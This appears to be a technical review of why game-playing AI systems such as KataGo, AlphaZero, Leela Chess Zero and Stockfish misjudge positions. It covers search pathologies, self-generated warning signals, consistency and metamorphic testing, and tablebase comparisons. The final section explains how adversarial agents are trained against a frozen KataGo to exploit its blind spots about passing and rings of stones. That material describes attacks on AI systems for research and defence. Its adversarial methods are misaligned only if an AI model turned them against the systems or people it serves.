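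The experiment used 500 generated games of 50 plies for each setting, with evaluations drawn from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to winning and losing positions. UCT searched each game with between 10 and 100,000 iterations. The experiment compared how often UCT chose a correct first move at each budget with how often it did so after 10 iterations.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search spread its visits widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

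The reason is easiest to see with a perfect evaluation function. For a critical rate of 1 and two moves per turn, the table gives the share of positions that are won for the agent at each depth below its move.

| Plies below the move | Right move | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The difference between the two moves' average values halves with every ply. A short search mostly evaluates positions near the top of the tree, where the right move is easy to distinguish. A long search that spreads its visits evenly averages in many deeper positions, where the two moves look almost the same. With 30 moves per turn, the difference shrinks thirtyfold at each ply, but at a critical rate of 0.5 it only about halves, even with 30 moves. Minimax with perfect evaluations would avoid this problem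 because it doesn't need to average.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can make UCT's decisions worse even with perfect evaluations, but their proof requires an extreme amount of exploration. For a search of 10,000 iterations, the exploration constant must be above 200,000, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. The experiments showed this pathology at much lower values than the proof requires.

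Unforgiving positions are common in real games. When Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, between 40% and 50% of the positions had rates above 0.9. But AlphaZero-style programs, unlike UCT, have a policy network that concentrates their visits on a few likely moves, so their averages contain far fewer of the positions that only bad play would reach. KataGo's results on the ten decisive positions fit this. More search replaced a winning move with a worse one in only one position, where KataGo found a winning move at 50,000 visits, preferred an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning move at 250,000.

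### Deciding how much to search

Extra search is worthwhile when the refutation is close enough for the search to read past it, as with KataGo's premature pass, or when evaluation errors vary from position to position and can cancel out. It helps very little when every position within reach contains the same misjudged pattern, which seems to be the case in the five positions that KataGo got wrong with a billion visits. Extra search is most likely to do harm when few moves are safe, neighbouring positions differ sharply, and much of the search is spent on moves that neither side would play.

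Zuckerman and colleagues built a version of minimax meant to detect when searching deeper would make a decision worse. It estimates the error of each value it passes up the tree, and keeps a position's direct evaluation when that would be more reliable than searching below it. In Pearl's game, at a depth of seven plies, it made over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary minimax. It also beat minimax at Kalah at every depth tested. However, it calculates the errors as if they were independent, which is least true in a blind spot. It also can't use alpha-beta pruning, so ordinary minimax can search deeper in the same time.

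As a simpler precaution, Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of an agent's decisions against its search budget before relying on the agent. This requires test positions with known answers. KataGo's curve for the premature pass would have shown that problem gone by 32 visits, but it would not have revealed the problem with the rings.

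## What signs of misjudgment does the agent's own search give?

Disagreement among a search-based agent's own estimates can be a sign of misjudgment. A move's value may change as the search continues, the search result may differ from the network's first estimate, or the policy head may favour a move that the value head scores as lost. An observer can check for these signs while the agent is running, without knowing the right answer. The signs give little or no warning when the estimates share an error, as happens when KataGo misjudges a ring of stones.

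### Win rates near 99%

Most people who analyse games with KataGo watch its win rate, its estimated chance of winning. Rendu (2023), in *Go players should not trust AI win rate*, used a large database of online and professional games to measure how often players of different strengths go on to win. They win much less often than KataGo estimates, even when they are professionals of the highest rank, and Rendu gives a formula that predicts their win rate from the player's strength and the move number. This doesn't mean that KataGo misjudges the positions, because people lose won games more often than it does.

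The win rate is also a poor warning sign because it barely changes near 0% or 100%. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026), 45.2% of the KataGo win rates used to train a Go-playing language model were below 1% or above 99%. If KataGo's lead fell from 60 points to 40, its win rate might stay above 99%, but its predicted score would drop. However, the predicted score comes from the same network and was also badly wrong in the games that KataGo lost by passing too early, so watching it wouldn't have helped.

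### Changes as the search grows

A program can record its preferred move and that move's value after 100, 200, 400 visits and so on. A late change in either suggests that the earlier answer was unreliable.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares such changes with the right answers. It uses Go endgame puzzles in which the board splits into small separate fights, so an exact solver can find every winning move. White can win each of the 22 original puzzles by half a point. With a strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in 73.6% of them on average. As the limit increased to 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose and then fell.

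In one puzzle, KataGo began to choose a winning move, P9, after 1,600 visits, but with deeper search it switched to C5, which loses. The switch was a reasonable sign that the position was difficult, but anyone who trusted the deeper search would have picked the wrong move.

Another puzzle has only one winning move, K1. Different searches suggested J13, E5 and F11, and after 25,600 visits almost all the visits were going to F11, a losing move. KataGo's win rate for every move stayed below 40%, although White was winning.

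KataGo also calculates a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated win rate minus a margin based on the number and spread of the evaluations. In the P9 puzzle this bound stayed high for the losing moves too. The margin accounts for spread in the evaluations, so it does not correct for an error that they all share.

Husna and Müller suggest measuring the errors separately for winning and losing moves. In Go every move either wins or loses with best play, so the win rates should approach 1 or 0, and similar win rates for both kinds of move indicate that the program has misjudged the position. Without a solver to identify the winning moves, though, similar win rates are ambiguous, because many of the easier positions in their tests had between four and ten winning moves, which should all have similar win rates.

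### The network's first estimate against the search

Once the search has evaluated the positions that can follow from a given position, the difference between the average of those evaluations and the network's first estimate for the given position shows roughly how wrong that estimate was. KataGo's documentation describes a method that uses this difference to correct other evaluations during the same search.

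KataGo uses the errors it finds during search to correct the network's estimates of similar positions. If the network rates a position at 0.60 but the positions beneath it in the search tree average 0.20, the observed error is 0.40. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves, any ban on recapturing a ko, and the 5 × 5 pattern of stones around the latest move. It averages the errors in each group and subtracts 35% of that average from the network's estimate. If the group's average error is also 0.40, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.46. When a bad tactic that the network overrates appears again elsewhere in the tree, the search starts from a lower estimate.

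This made KataGo 30 to 60 Elo stronger, enough to score about 54% to 59% against the version without it. The network's errors on local tactics must therefore be fairly consistent, and searching a few plies deeper must often reveal them. A large ring doesn't fit in a 5 × 5 window. More importantly, if the positions deeper in the search tree also contain the ring and the network gives them all 0.98, the observed error is close to zero.

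KataGo makes a similar comparison for the policy. It measures how far the distribution of visits has moved from the priors, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. During training, KataGo assigns about half the weight to positions in proportion to this divergence. The divergence is also available during play, when a large value means that the search favors a different move from the network's first choice.

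### A game small enough to check completely

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for contradictions between AlphaZero's policy and value heads. They trained it on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every prediction against the true result. Training took 500,000 games with 25 search iterations per move. AlphaZero then played 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent across five random seeds, moving first in some and second in others. It quickly learned optimal play, which in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw.

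The squared error of a value prediction is (z − v)², where z is the true result and v is the prediction. The largest possible error is 4, as when the prediction is +1 and the true result is −1. In a drawn position the error can't exceed 1, so any error above 1 means the network favours the losing player. AlphaZero had a noticeable group of errors above 1 and another above 3.5. In a won position, an error of 3.5 means the network predicted a value of −0.87, which is a winning chance of less than 7%.

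About 4% of positions had errors above 3. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some, the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. This can happen because the training formula penalises each head for its own errors but has no term for contradictions between them.

The agent could play perfectly with this network because its search often reached the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. It also did not need to enter most of the positions the network misjudged. Grupen and colleagues describe the faults as "masked by search", and a test of playing strength would not have revealed them.

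The researchers looked for misjudged positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by having AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always taking the move that its search rated least likely. They then checked the endgame positions against the true results. In 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, they found 10,241 positions with errors above 1 in all three separately trained models. The average error was 2.63, equivalent to giving a won position about a 19% chance of winning. Connect Four had 52,768 such positions. Ordinary games would contain far fewer, since both sides had to play very badly to reach them.

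### VISA-VIS

Grupen and colleagues propose a correction, VISA-VIS, that changes training in two ways. First, the agent sometimes chooses its move by looking one ply ahead with the value head instead of following the search. The choice of method is unpredictable, so training pushes the policy and value heads towards agreement. Second, for every training position, the program adds the rotated, mirrored or colour-reversed copy whose value differs most from the original's.

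In ordinary tic-tac-toe, this cut the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%, and the average error on positions outside the training games fell from 1.44 to 0.64. The table gives the results for the misjudged positions in the larger games. Misalignment is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a policy calculated from the values one ply ahead.

| Game | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, VISA-VIS | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, VISA-VIS |
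|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

VISA-VIS learned 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe about as fast as AlphaZero and Connect Four somewhat faster. But the remaining average errors are above 1, the level at which the researchers counted a position as misjudged. The comparison also favours VISA-VIS, because the researchers had selected positions that AlphaZero misjudged.

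Misalignment is a less useful warning sign of misjudgment than these results suggest. Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero that started its games from random positions, so its training covered the whole of tic-tac-toe. Its value estimates were almost perfect, yet its misalignment was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's.

This may be because the value-based policy gives each move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. If a position has four moves, all winning, and the values are exactly right, each move gets 25%. If the agent's policy always plays the same one, the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39, which is almost the same as the average for the misjudged 4 × 4 positions. A high divergence may therefore simply mean that the agent has picked one of several equally good moves.

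A low figure does not rule out misjudgment either. Before KataGo loses a ring, its value head typically rates the ring as safe and its search favors moves elsewhere, which is consistent with that rating.

### Why several networks can make the same mistake

Another approach is to evaluate a position with several networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement as a warning. Write the output of network i as

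$$v_i = t + b + e_i$$

where t is the true value, b is an error that all the networks share, and eᵢ is the error of that network alone. When we subtract one output from another, both t and b cancel. The spread of the outputs therefore measures only the individual errors. If a position is lost (−1) and three networks give it 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, they agree closely and are all wrong by almost 2.

If three networks each misjudged 5% of 100,000 positions independently, we would expect them to share only about a dozen mistakes. Grupen and colleagues' three models shared over 10,000. The models started from different random weights, but each learned from its own good play, so all three had seen few examples of the positions that bad play produces. Networks of the same design also tend to learn the same shortcuts most easily, and a shortcut that works in nearly every training game can remain in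 all three networks.

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a transformer all have the weakness that Wang and colleagues found. In an ensemble, these Go programs might have disagreed about how safe a ring of stones was, or they might all have judged it safe.

A network that has learned from different games is more likely to disagree with the agent's own. In the games where KataGo passed too early, the adversary's network predicted the score accurately, so comparing the two networks' predictions would have given a clear warning. However, the adversary's network had learned by playing against KataGo, so someone had already found the weakness.

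### Learned estimates of error

Since 2021, KataGo's network has also predicted how wrong its own values are likely to be. The training target is a weighted average of the search's values on the current turn and later ones,

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k V_{t+k}, \qquad \lambda \approx \tfrac{5}{6}$$

where V is the searched value at the root on each turn. One output of the network predicts this average, and another predicts the squared error of that prediction. During play, a visit with a high predicted error counts as only a fraction of a visit, and one with a low predicted error counts as more than one.

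According to the documentation, the estimate is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls when it ends. Together with another change to the search, described below, it made KataGo about 50 Elo stronger than a well-tuned version of the previous release. This is good evidence that the estimate carries information about ordinary tactical errors.

Whether the network's error prediction can warn of a ring depends on the training games. Suppose the searched value stays at 0.98 for eight turns, then drops to −1 when the ring is captured. The turns from the capture onward have 23% of the weight, so the average is about 0.52 and the squared error of a 0.98 prediction is about 0.21. The network could learn to expect an error in such positions. But if neither side attacks the ring in self-play, the value remains near 0.98 and the network learns to expect almost no error, so the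 same gap in training causes both the misjudgment and the network's confidence in it.

*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard et al., 2026) proposes a separate output that filters overconfident moves, but doesn't report how many errors the output detects.

### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

Ordinary MCTS passes only an average back to the root. Recent variants also track how much the values beneath a move differ. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, stores their variance alongside the average, which takes three extra lines of code and no noticeable computing time. The search then explores more where the values vary widely. In Weichart's tests, the new selection rules matched or outperformed the corresponding rules that ignore variance.

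KataGo's other 2021 change works similarly. It scales the exploration constant c roughly by the standard deviation of the values beneath a position. This makes sense when the values differ because the position is unsettled. But when they are all wrong by the same amount, the standard deviation is small, so KataGo explores less when it should explore more.

The method in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a distribution of values for each move, so the agent can judge a move by its worst outcomes. Suppose one move has 90 evaluations of 0.9 and 10 of −1, while another always gets 0.6. The first has the better average, 0.71, but its worst tenth averages −1, so an agent that judges moves by their worst tenth prefers the second. The method reduced catastrophic outcomes in planning problems involving chance. In Go, it might preserve evidence of a refutation that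 averaging hides, but a search also finds bad outcomes after good moves because it explores blunders.

*Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search* (2026) separates the uncertainty in a move's value into the parts that come from rewards, chance events and the estimated values at the next step, in order to decide where the search should visit next. Like the methods above, this helps when the search has too few samples, but not when the evaluation function gives the same wrong answer each time.

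Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) address that problem more directly in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* by trying to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data. Their program estimates how unfamiliar a position is, for example by counting visits to similar positions during training, and gives unfamiliar positions a high uncertainty. The search passes this uncertainty back to the root along with the position's value.

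At each move the program averages the standard deviations of the individual evaluations, so its estimate of uncertainty doesn't shrink merely because the search runs longer. If each standard deviation is 0.2, the average after ten thousand visits is still 0.2, whereas treating the errors as independent would have reduced it to 0.002. The average remains a valid upper bound even when all the errors are the same.

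The difficulty is recognising an unfamiliar position, because a board with a large ring may resemble thousands of ordinary boards in everything but the ring. Oren and colleagues used their method to help agents explore while learning, including on a task of writing programs in a very simple computer language. They didn't test whether it detects misjudged positions. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* also uses uncertainty during training, to choose positions from which self-play branches into extra games.

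### Tension on the board

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, use KataGo to measure how much the fights on a board depend on one another. KataGo first predicts who will own each point. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, ask for new predictions, and repeat this many times. Two groups are strongly linked if their predicted ownership tends to shift together or in opposite directions. The strength of a link is

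$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here d is the distance between the groups, L₀ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance, Δ is the change in a group's predicted ownership, and the bar marks an average over the added stones. E is larger for groups with fewer liberties. The calculation also includes contested empty areas. The researchers put all the links in a table and call its largest eigenvalue tension. Tension is high when many groups and areas are strongly linked at once.

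Tension is largely independent of the win rate, so it could provide additional information. A 99% win rate might be less reliable in a tangled position than on a settled board. This is a guess, because Cerioli and colleagues used tension to compare styles of play and didn't test whether it warns of KataGo's errors.

It would probably fail for the ring. If KataGo predicts with high confidence that the ring is alive, adding a stone hardly changes the ring's predicted ownership. Δ is then close to zero, and so are its links, no matter how few liberties the ring has left.

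### The signals in the known games

The cases from earlier sections show when some of these signals appeared or could have appeared.

| Case | Signal | When |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, game four | Very unlikely move by the opponent | Move 78, one ply before AlphaGo's reply |
| AlphaGo, game four | Fall in value | Move 87, eight plies after the reply |
| KataGo's rings | Fall in win rate | Often one move before the capture |
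| KataGo's rings, games lost at 1,600 visits | Switch to a winning move at 500,000 visits | At the last chance to escape, in 8 of 10 positions |
| KataGo's rings, games lost at 1 million visits | Switch to a winning move at 1 billion visits | In none of 5 positions |
| AlphaZero's early pass | Fall in the pass's value during the search | Before the pass, from 1.0 to 0.23 in one instance |

A fall in the agent's estimated value from one turn to the next came too late to help KataGo, and probably too late to help AlphaGo. If Leela Zero's analysis of game four is right, AlphaGo could still have saved the game at move 83, but its estimate did not fall until move 87.

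A check that flags unlikely moves would have caught Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game in time for AlphaGo to spend longer on its reply. It would also have flagged AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which was just as unlikely but excellent. Against KataGo's adversary, which often plays moves that look aimless, the check might have flagged so many moves that nobody could tell which one was dangerous.

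The deeper search gave a useful warning an average of about six moves before the capture, but it needed roughly 300 times as many visits. KataGo would have needed a way to identify the turn on which to use it. Using it on every turn would mean playing with 500,000 visits per move, and the adversary still won most of its games against KataGo at a million.

AlphaZero's early pass would have taken much less work to prevent. Before moving, a program could check whether the most-visited move still has the highest value, and keep searching if it doesn't.

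## How can an evaluation be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

When a club player disagrees with KataGo about who is winning, the player is nearly always wrong, and a world champion would not do much better. So nobody can check a superhuman program's evaluations by hand. Matches measure the program's overall strength but don't reveal which of its evaluations were false. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) describe this as the oracle problem in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester the correct output.

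When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still compare the program's answers with one another. For example, a tester can take a chess position, give White's arrangement to Black and Black's to White, and switch whose turn it is. The player to move must have the same prospects in both positions, even if nobody knows whether that player is winning. If a program values one position at 0.8 for the player to move and the other at 0.1, at least one of those values is wrong.

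Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define such checks in general. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs, a₁, …, aₙ the program's answers and y₁, …, yₙ the unknown true answers. The tester needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that Q must hold of the true answers whenever P holds of the inputs. The program is consistent if its own answers satisfy Q in all such cases:

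$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

Suppose P holds but the program's answers violate Q. The true answers satisfy Q, so at least one of the program's answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. If Q says that two values must be equal, the gap between the program's two answers also sets a minimum size for the larger error. In the example, if the true value is t, the errors |0.8 − t| and |0.1 − t| add up to at least 0.7, so the larger one is at least 0.35.

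### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, with four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result, so the value should stay the same.
- If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- Swapping the two sides' arrangements, as in the example above, changes nothing in any position.
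- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should leave its evaluation about the same.

The last check is a little less strict than the others, because an accurate estimate can shift slightly as the game nears its end. For the board symmetries, the researchers generated random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The other positions came from the middle of master games. Leela evaluated 400 positions in each search, enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its two values differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to +1.

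| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large gaps are much rarer than small ones. About 180 of the random positions and 120 of the recommended moves had gaps above 0.5, which equals 25 percentage points of winning chance if there are no draws. In the examples the researchers show, turning or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated winning chance by up to 69 percentage points.

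The low figures for swapped sides probably result from Leela's design. AlphaZero's network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the sides gives it almost the same input twice. An engine built this way would pass the check even if its evaluations were poor.

Leela failed the recommended-move check in a position from a master game. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Leela values a position by the best move it has found, so the 68% was its estimate for the blunder itself. Black may well have had a better move. The check found a bad decision as well as a bad estimate, although 68% is far from certainty.

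Larger searches made Leela more consistent. With no search, 3.2% of recommended moves produced a gap above 0.5, compared with 0.03% at 400 positions. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of gap counted. The researchers measured this only for recommended moves, where some improvement is expected anyway. A search usually spends much of its effort on positions that follow the move it ends up recommending, so the search after that move examines many of the same positions.

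Random testing is inefficient at finding the rare large gaps. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which kept the positions with the largest gaps, combined and altered them, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. So the percentages in the table depend on how the tester chose the positions and aren't an estimate of how often a deliberate search would find failures.

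### The same checks on Stockfish

Stockfish, the other leading open-source engine, uses alpha-beta search with a small, fast neural network as its evaluation function. Fluri and colleagues found that it needed to search about 81,000 positions to play as well as Leela did with 400. With its older, hand-written evaluation function, Stockfish needed 4.1 million.

| Stockfish's evaluation function | Positions searched | Gaps over 0.5, lowest to highest of the four checks |
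|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Hand-written | 4.1 million | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Hand-written | 81,000 | 1.0% to 6.9% |

These rates look far worse than Leela's, but the two engines use their scales differently. Leela reports a certain win only when it has found a forced mate, whereas Stockfish reports 100% as soon as its advantage is large enough, which widens the gaps between its evaluations.

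Comparing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function with its network is safer. At equal playing strength, the hand-written function failed less often, but it lost this advantage when both were limited to searching 81,000 positions. The extra search had therefore made it more consistent, and we can't tell from consistency which evaluation function is better.

### A replication with a different verdict

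Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Méndez and colleagues applied it to more than 40,000 chess positions and found that the engine Stockfish deviated from the expected behaviour on every relation they tried. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the study, then changed its conditions because they doubted two of the original choices. Many of the positions were random arrangements or checkmate problems, and Stockfish had searched only ten plies. Four titled players they interviewed all considered ten plies too shallow for any use.

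A pair of scores counted as a violation if the scores differed by more than a set number of centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and by more than a set share of their combined size. Without the second condition, a change from 1,000 to 1,100 would count as much as one from 50 to 150. Under the original conditions, Martin and colleagues got nearly the same results as before. With the sides swapped, between 10% and 31% of positions were violations, depending on how strict the limits were.

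The researchers had expected deeper search to remove the violations, but it did not do so on the original positions. At 15 and 20 plies, violations with swapped sides rose by about seven percentage points on average. Using only positions from real games made little difference overall at ten plies, but searching such positions to 20 plies lowered the rate by almost eight percentage points. In a further 21,000 positions from the online chess site Lichess, also searched to 20 plies, reflecting the board produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and hardly any when the limit was above 30 centipawns.

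The violations also appeared and disappeared as search depth changed. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at 20 plies. With the sides swapped, it gave Black 2.17, enough to win. At 19 and 21 plies, the two scores agreed within the researchers' medium limits. Martin and colleagues let Stockfish search 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each, and the violations eventually stopped in every one.

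The researchers then looked for the cause in Stockfish's source code. Stockfish lists the legal moves in some order, and transforming the board changes that order. Alpha-beta search skips branches based on what it has already searched, and Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to decide where to search deeper. A different starting order can therefore lead it through different lines. When the researchers forced the order to match, the gap disappeared completely in 95% of the random positions and 64% of the Lichess positions at 10 plies. At 20 plies, it disappeared in only 10% and 5%, though about half of the gaps became negligible.

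Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature of the search. A fix would take more computing time without making Stockfish stronger. They conclude that metamorphic testing is "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish".

### Two meanings of a fault

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define failure differently. Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether the checks reveal programming faults that need repair, while Fluri and colleagues count any false evaluation as a failure, whatever its cause. If Stockfish gives equivalent positions different values, at least one value is wrong, even if the difference comes from move ordering that works as intended.

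In Fluri and colleagues' tests of Leela, the random pawnless positions had the highest failure rate, and more search reduced the failures. Large gaps in real positions were so rare that finding many of them took hundreds of thousands of positions. At a rate of 0.03%, a set of 21,000 would contain about six such gaps.

Even at 20 plies, Martin and colleagues found very large gaps in 0.4% of the Lichess positions and in more than 3% of the random ones. In each case, Stockfish found a forced mate in a position but missed it in the mirror image. However, the researchers' manual review suggests that many of these positions were already lopsided. A score of eight pawns and a forced mate are far apart in centipawns, but both mean that the game is won, so much of the gap would disappear on a scale of winning chances.

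For a user deciding whether to trust an evaluation, the size of the gap between a position's evaluation and its mirror image's matters more than the cause. Comparing the two at 20 plies showed that Carlsen's position needed more search. But the check requires a second search, and the same computing time could have been used to search the original position a ply or so deeper.

### Endgames with known answers

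The right answer is known for some chess positions. Programmers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces by enumerating positions backward from the end of the game, and tablebases store the outcomes. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with the tablebases for endgames of three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

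The four-piece endgames provided 20.6 million positions in which the choice of move could matter. Without search, Leela's policy network chose the wrong move in 47,581 of them. Searching for 400 iterations reduced the number of mistakes to 714, and searching for 1,600 reduced it to 89. Haque's (2021) master's thesis on the same experiments added about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen.

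| Search iterations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.03% |

The five-piece endgame was chosen for its difficulty, which accounts for part of the increase. Still, the four-piece figures are not a reliable guide to how Leela plays with 20 pieces on the board.

A tablebase also shows which value was wrong, which a consistency check can't do. In one ending, White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a rook. Leela's network valued the position after a drawing king move at 0.91 and the position after a winning one at 0.85. The search needed about 12,000 iterations to switch to a winning move. In a five-piece position in Haque's thesis, searches of up to 36 iterations chose a winning move, but those of 37 to 80,187 iterations chose moves that only draw.

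With exact answers, researchers can also sort mistakes by type and find blind spots. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) looked at endings where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn. Without search, Stockfish threw away the win in only 0.26% of the won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of those mistakes, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly. Stockfish was therefore about five times as likely to go wrong when the pawn was under attack as when it wasn't, although human players seldom go wrong in that situation.

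Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. The closest substitute is the exact solver for endgame puzzles that Husna and Müller used. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports games between this solver and KataGo, starting from positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver won all 120 of its games as White, while KataGo won 109 as White.

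Strong play had hidden such errors before. Husna and Müller recall that two top programs for the board game awari were thought almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that they had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. With extra training targets, the agents matched the solution perfectly on a 10 × 11 bar, but not on a 9 × 10 bar or in Connect Four.

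Most of these tests check an agent's moves. Grupen and colleagues found with tic-tac-toe that an agent can choose every move correctly even when many of its network's value estimates are badly wrong. A tester who has exact answers should therefore check the values as well.

### Asking a different engine

Outside solved endings, a tester can compare an engine's evaluation with that of another engine, preferably one that searches differently. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tried this in *Chess AI* with Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position that strong players at a 1987 tournament could not solve until the former world champion Mikhail Tal did. In the corrected version, White mates in 15 moves, starting with a knight check and later giving up the knight while already behind in material.

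After searching 60 million positions, Leela gave White a 4.9% chance with the winning move, a check, and at most 5.9% with any other. Stockfish found the mate after about 24 minutes, at a nominal depth of 37 plies. Leela had spent 92.5% of its search on a capture and 7.4%, or about 4.4 million positions, on the check. When the researchers played the check for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, about a hundredth of the number Stockfish needed from the same position. Leela could therefore solve the problem, but it had not searched the right move enough.

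*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a similar case in chess, where Leela's policy network missed a forced mate that a conventional alpha-beta engine would typically find almost at once.

Disagreement between two engines doesn't show which one is right. In Plaskett's puzzle, Stockfish's answer counts because a forced mate is a proof, which anyone can check by following the moves to the end and confirming that Black has no escape. When two engines only give different estimates, such as 60% and 30%, there is no proof to check.

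The second engine can also share the mistake. In the original version of the puzzle, White wins, but without the forced mate. Stockfish gave White about 16% at 30 plies and left the winning move out of its top five, then gave White 91% at 39 plies. A tester comparing the engines at 30 plies would have found that both rated White as losing. The judge's own answer can change with search depth. In a position from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Stockfish put Black 6.37 pawns ahead at 12 plies and found a forced mate at 18.

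### Errors that pass every check

An evaluation function that returned 0 for every position would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks, because rotating the board, swapping the sides or playing a move would never change its output. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that an engine can "fail consistently" and that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors.

Testing KataGo on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped boards probably wouldn't expose its misjudgment of cyclic groups, because a ring of stones is still a ring after each change. If the network rates the ring as safe on one board, it will probably do so on all of them. Playing KataGo's recommended move wouldn't expose the error early either, because its estimated chance of winning tends to stay above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured.

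The check has to change the feature that causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues did this by recolouring a single stone to break the ring. Their paired boards fully meet the definition of a consistency check, and many versions of KataGo failed it. But they knew which stone to recolour only because they had already found the ring using their adversary.

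## Can trained opponents find the blind spots, and does retraining remove them?

Trained opponents can find blind spots that nobody has thought to look for. Go players had used KataGo as a partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its mistakes about passing and rings before the adversaries did. Retraining has worked well against each known adversary. But whenever researchers trained a new adversary against a repaired KataGo, they found another way to beat it.

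### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary learns much as KataGo does, except that it plays its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program stores only the positions where it is the adversary's turn, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The attacker has gray-box access, meaning they can feed any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs but can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access.

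The adversary's search chooses its own moves by the ordinary selection rule, but draws KataGo's moves at random with the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap wins for the adversary (+1) unless KataGo plays one defensive move, in which case the adversary loses (−1), and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2%. With enough visits, ordinary MCTS would find the defence and value the trap near −1. The adversary's search sends only about 2% of its visits to the defence, so it values the trap at 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and plays it.

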